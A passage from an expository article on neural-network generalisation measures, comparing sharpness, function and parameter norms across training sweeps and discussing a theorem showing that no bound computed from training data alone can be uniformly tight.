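| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| VGG13 | 13.4% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 33.0% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 59.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% |

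The size of the disturbance mattered far more than the choice between total and highest curvature. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, using the larger disturbance cut contradictions from 49.5% to 3.4% and raised the share of variation in the gap explained by a linear regression from 0.21 to 0.68. The sharpness measure also improved on its own, with total curvature wrong for 63.4% of all pairs of these networks and its finite-scale version wrong for 19.1%.

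The pattern also held for most networks trained with AdamW. For ResNet18, the larger disturbance lowered the contradiction rate for sharpness and the function norm from 44.1% to 3.6%. But for vision transformers without layer normalisation, it raised the contradiction rate for total curvature and the parameter norm from 24.5% to 39.5%.

Leaving out the pairs on which two measures disagree would lower the error rate for almost any two decent measures, so a low rate doesn't prove that the two belong together. On the VGG13 networks with batch normalisation, finite-scale total sharpness alone misorders 21.2% of pairs and the function norm alone misorders 24.1%. If their mistakes were independent, about 8% of the pairs on which they agree would be misordered. They agree on about 58% of all pairs, and the observed error rate on those was 2.8%. Each measure therefore tends to be right where the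 other is wrong, which is better evidence for the two-factor theory than the low rate itself.

### Comparing different architectures

The function norm did much better than the parameter norm when Cheng and colleagues pooled several sweeps. These are the contradiction rates with finite-scale total sharpness:

| Networks pooled | Number | With function norm | With parameter norm |
|---|---|---|---|
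| ResNet18 and VGG13, with and without batch normalisation, SGD | 152 | 2.1% | 29.9% |
| The same architectures, SGD and AdamW | 309 | 6.6% | 27.0% |
| ResNet18, VGG13 and WideResNet with normalisation, two datasets | 88 | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| The same three, with and without normalisation, two datasets | 223 | 2.7% | 30.7% |

The parameter norm can still predict generalisation within a single sweep. For WideResNet networks with batch normalisation, trained with SGD on CIFAR-100, it did about as well as the function norm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps the sizes of the layers in balance, so the freedom to rescale them distorts the norm less. That balance need not be the same across architectures.

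Pooling can also hide failures. The last row of the table includes 47 WideResNets without batch normalisation. Among those networks alone, the same two measures had a contradiction rate of 31.3%. The pooled rate is still only 2.7%, because pairs within that group make up only about 4% of all pairs.

No combination of two measures explained that group well. The best of the sixteen had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, while the function norm alone misordered 29.1% of all pairs, so adding sharpness hardly helped. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better versions of the two measures would be enough or a third factor is missing.

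The function norm's success has another possible explanation. Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, whereas the 2019 sweep used error. Cross-entropy is higher for more confident mistakes, and larger outputs make a network's mistakes more confident. Suppose a network mislabels 10% of test images, and for each one the correct class's output is three below that of one wrong class and far above the rest. These images add about 0.30 to the test loss. Doubling all the outputs raises that to about 0.60 without changing any predicted class, while the training loss, already near zero, barely changes. The function norm and the gap in loss both rise, although the network makes the same errors. Scoring the same networks by their gap in error would show how much of the result still holds.

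### Optimisation

Optimisation measures describe the training run rather than the trained network. Jiang and colleagues tested the number of steps a network took to reach a loss of 0.1, the number it took to go from 0.1 to 0.01, and the variance of the gradient across training examples, measured after one epoch and at the end of training.

Networks that took longer to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, which contradicts a theory that faster training leads to better generalisation. The time taken to go from 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no relation to the gap (Ψ = −0.016). The early result held up on repeated runs and on SVHN, but much of it probably reflects regularisation. The score for the number of early steps is −0.861 along dropout, −0.664 along batch size and −0.628 along weight decay, but 0.440 along depth. Dropout, for example, slows training and also narrows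 the gap, so it could produce the correlation without speed having any effect.

Gradient noise at the end of training looked more promising, because its score was positive along all seven hyperparameters. Jiang and colleagues link it to flatness, since a solution that stays stable at a high learning rate should have less variable gradients. But it was also one of the few measures whose results changed noticeably on repetition. Its Ψ fell from 0.292 in the main run to an average of 0.221 over five runs, and its score along dropout fell from 0.119 to 0.004. On SVHN its Ψ was 0.131 and its tau only 0.059. Gradient noise after the first epoch had a much lower Ψ, at 0.098 in the main run and 0.026 on average.

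### What a theorem about tight bounds means for ranking

The bounds behind many of these measures are far too loose. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) showed a limit on how far better proofs could fix this. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every source of data. They proved that no bound computed only from the training set, the trained network and the family of functions can be uniformly tight when the family is rich compared with the training set. If the family has VC dimension $d$ and the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, any such bound must sometimes miss the true error by at least about one eighth.

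Suppose a family of networks can label 1,000 images in every possible way, and one of these networks has trained on 500 of the images and fits them all. If the true labels of the other 500 match the network's answers, its error over all 1,000 is zero. If those labels are coin flips, it gets about 250 wrong, an error of 25%. The training set and the network are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only these must predict the same error for both. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 12.5%, which is off by one eighth in either case.

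The theorem implies that any estimate of this kind, whatever its formula, fails either on some very simple algorithms that output the correct answer or on roughly half of all combinations of fitting algorithm and data source.

A bound that also takes the training algorithm into account can do better for some algorithms. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same function, its training error is a fair estimate of its true error. For algorithms that learn, Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm does well on certain groups of tasks, no bound can be tight for it on every task. One of their examples uses arithmetic modulo 11, where two different linear functions agree on only one input in 11. A learned function is therefore either always right or wrong on about 91% of inputs. For the algorithms they study, which favour one group of these functions, no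 estimate is within 0.45 of the true error with a probability above 0.6. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin flip achieves a probability of 0.5.

Gastpar and colleagues count bounds based on VC dimension, spectral norms, path norms and sharpness among those the first theorem covers, but acknowledge that others may disagree. They stress that the theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular algorithm and dataset. It therefore does not contradict the tight bounds described earlier for specific networks on specific data.

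The theorem is about the size of the error, while a sweep tests only whether a measure ranks networks correctly, which a loose bound can still do. But a similar argument shows that no measure computed only from the networks and their training set can rank all networks correctly on all data. Two networks can fit the same training set but disagree on some new images, and the better network is the one that matches the true labels on those images. The measure ranks the two networks the same way whichever labels are true, so it must be wrong in one case.

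This doesn't undermine the 2019 scores, because a measure has to do much less to score well in a sweep. The networks come from a few training methods and are trained on photographs with sensible labels, so a measure can rank them well because of regularities in that setting. Gastpar and colleagues say that sharpness, likewise, might estimate error well for SGD from random starting weights even though it cannot do so for every algorithm. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for large networks state which data or algorithms it assumes. The GPT-2 results show why the algorithm should be stated, since sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap under AdamW.
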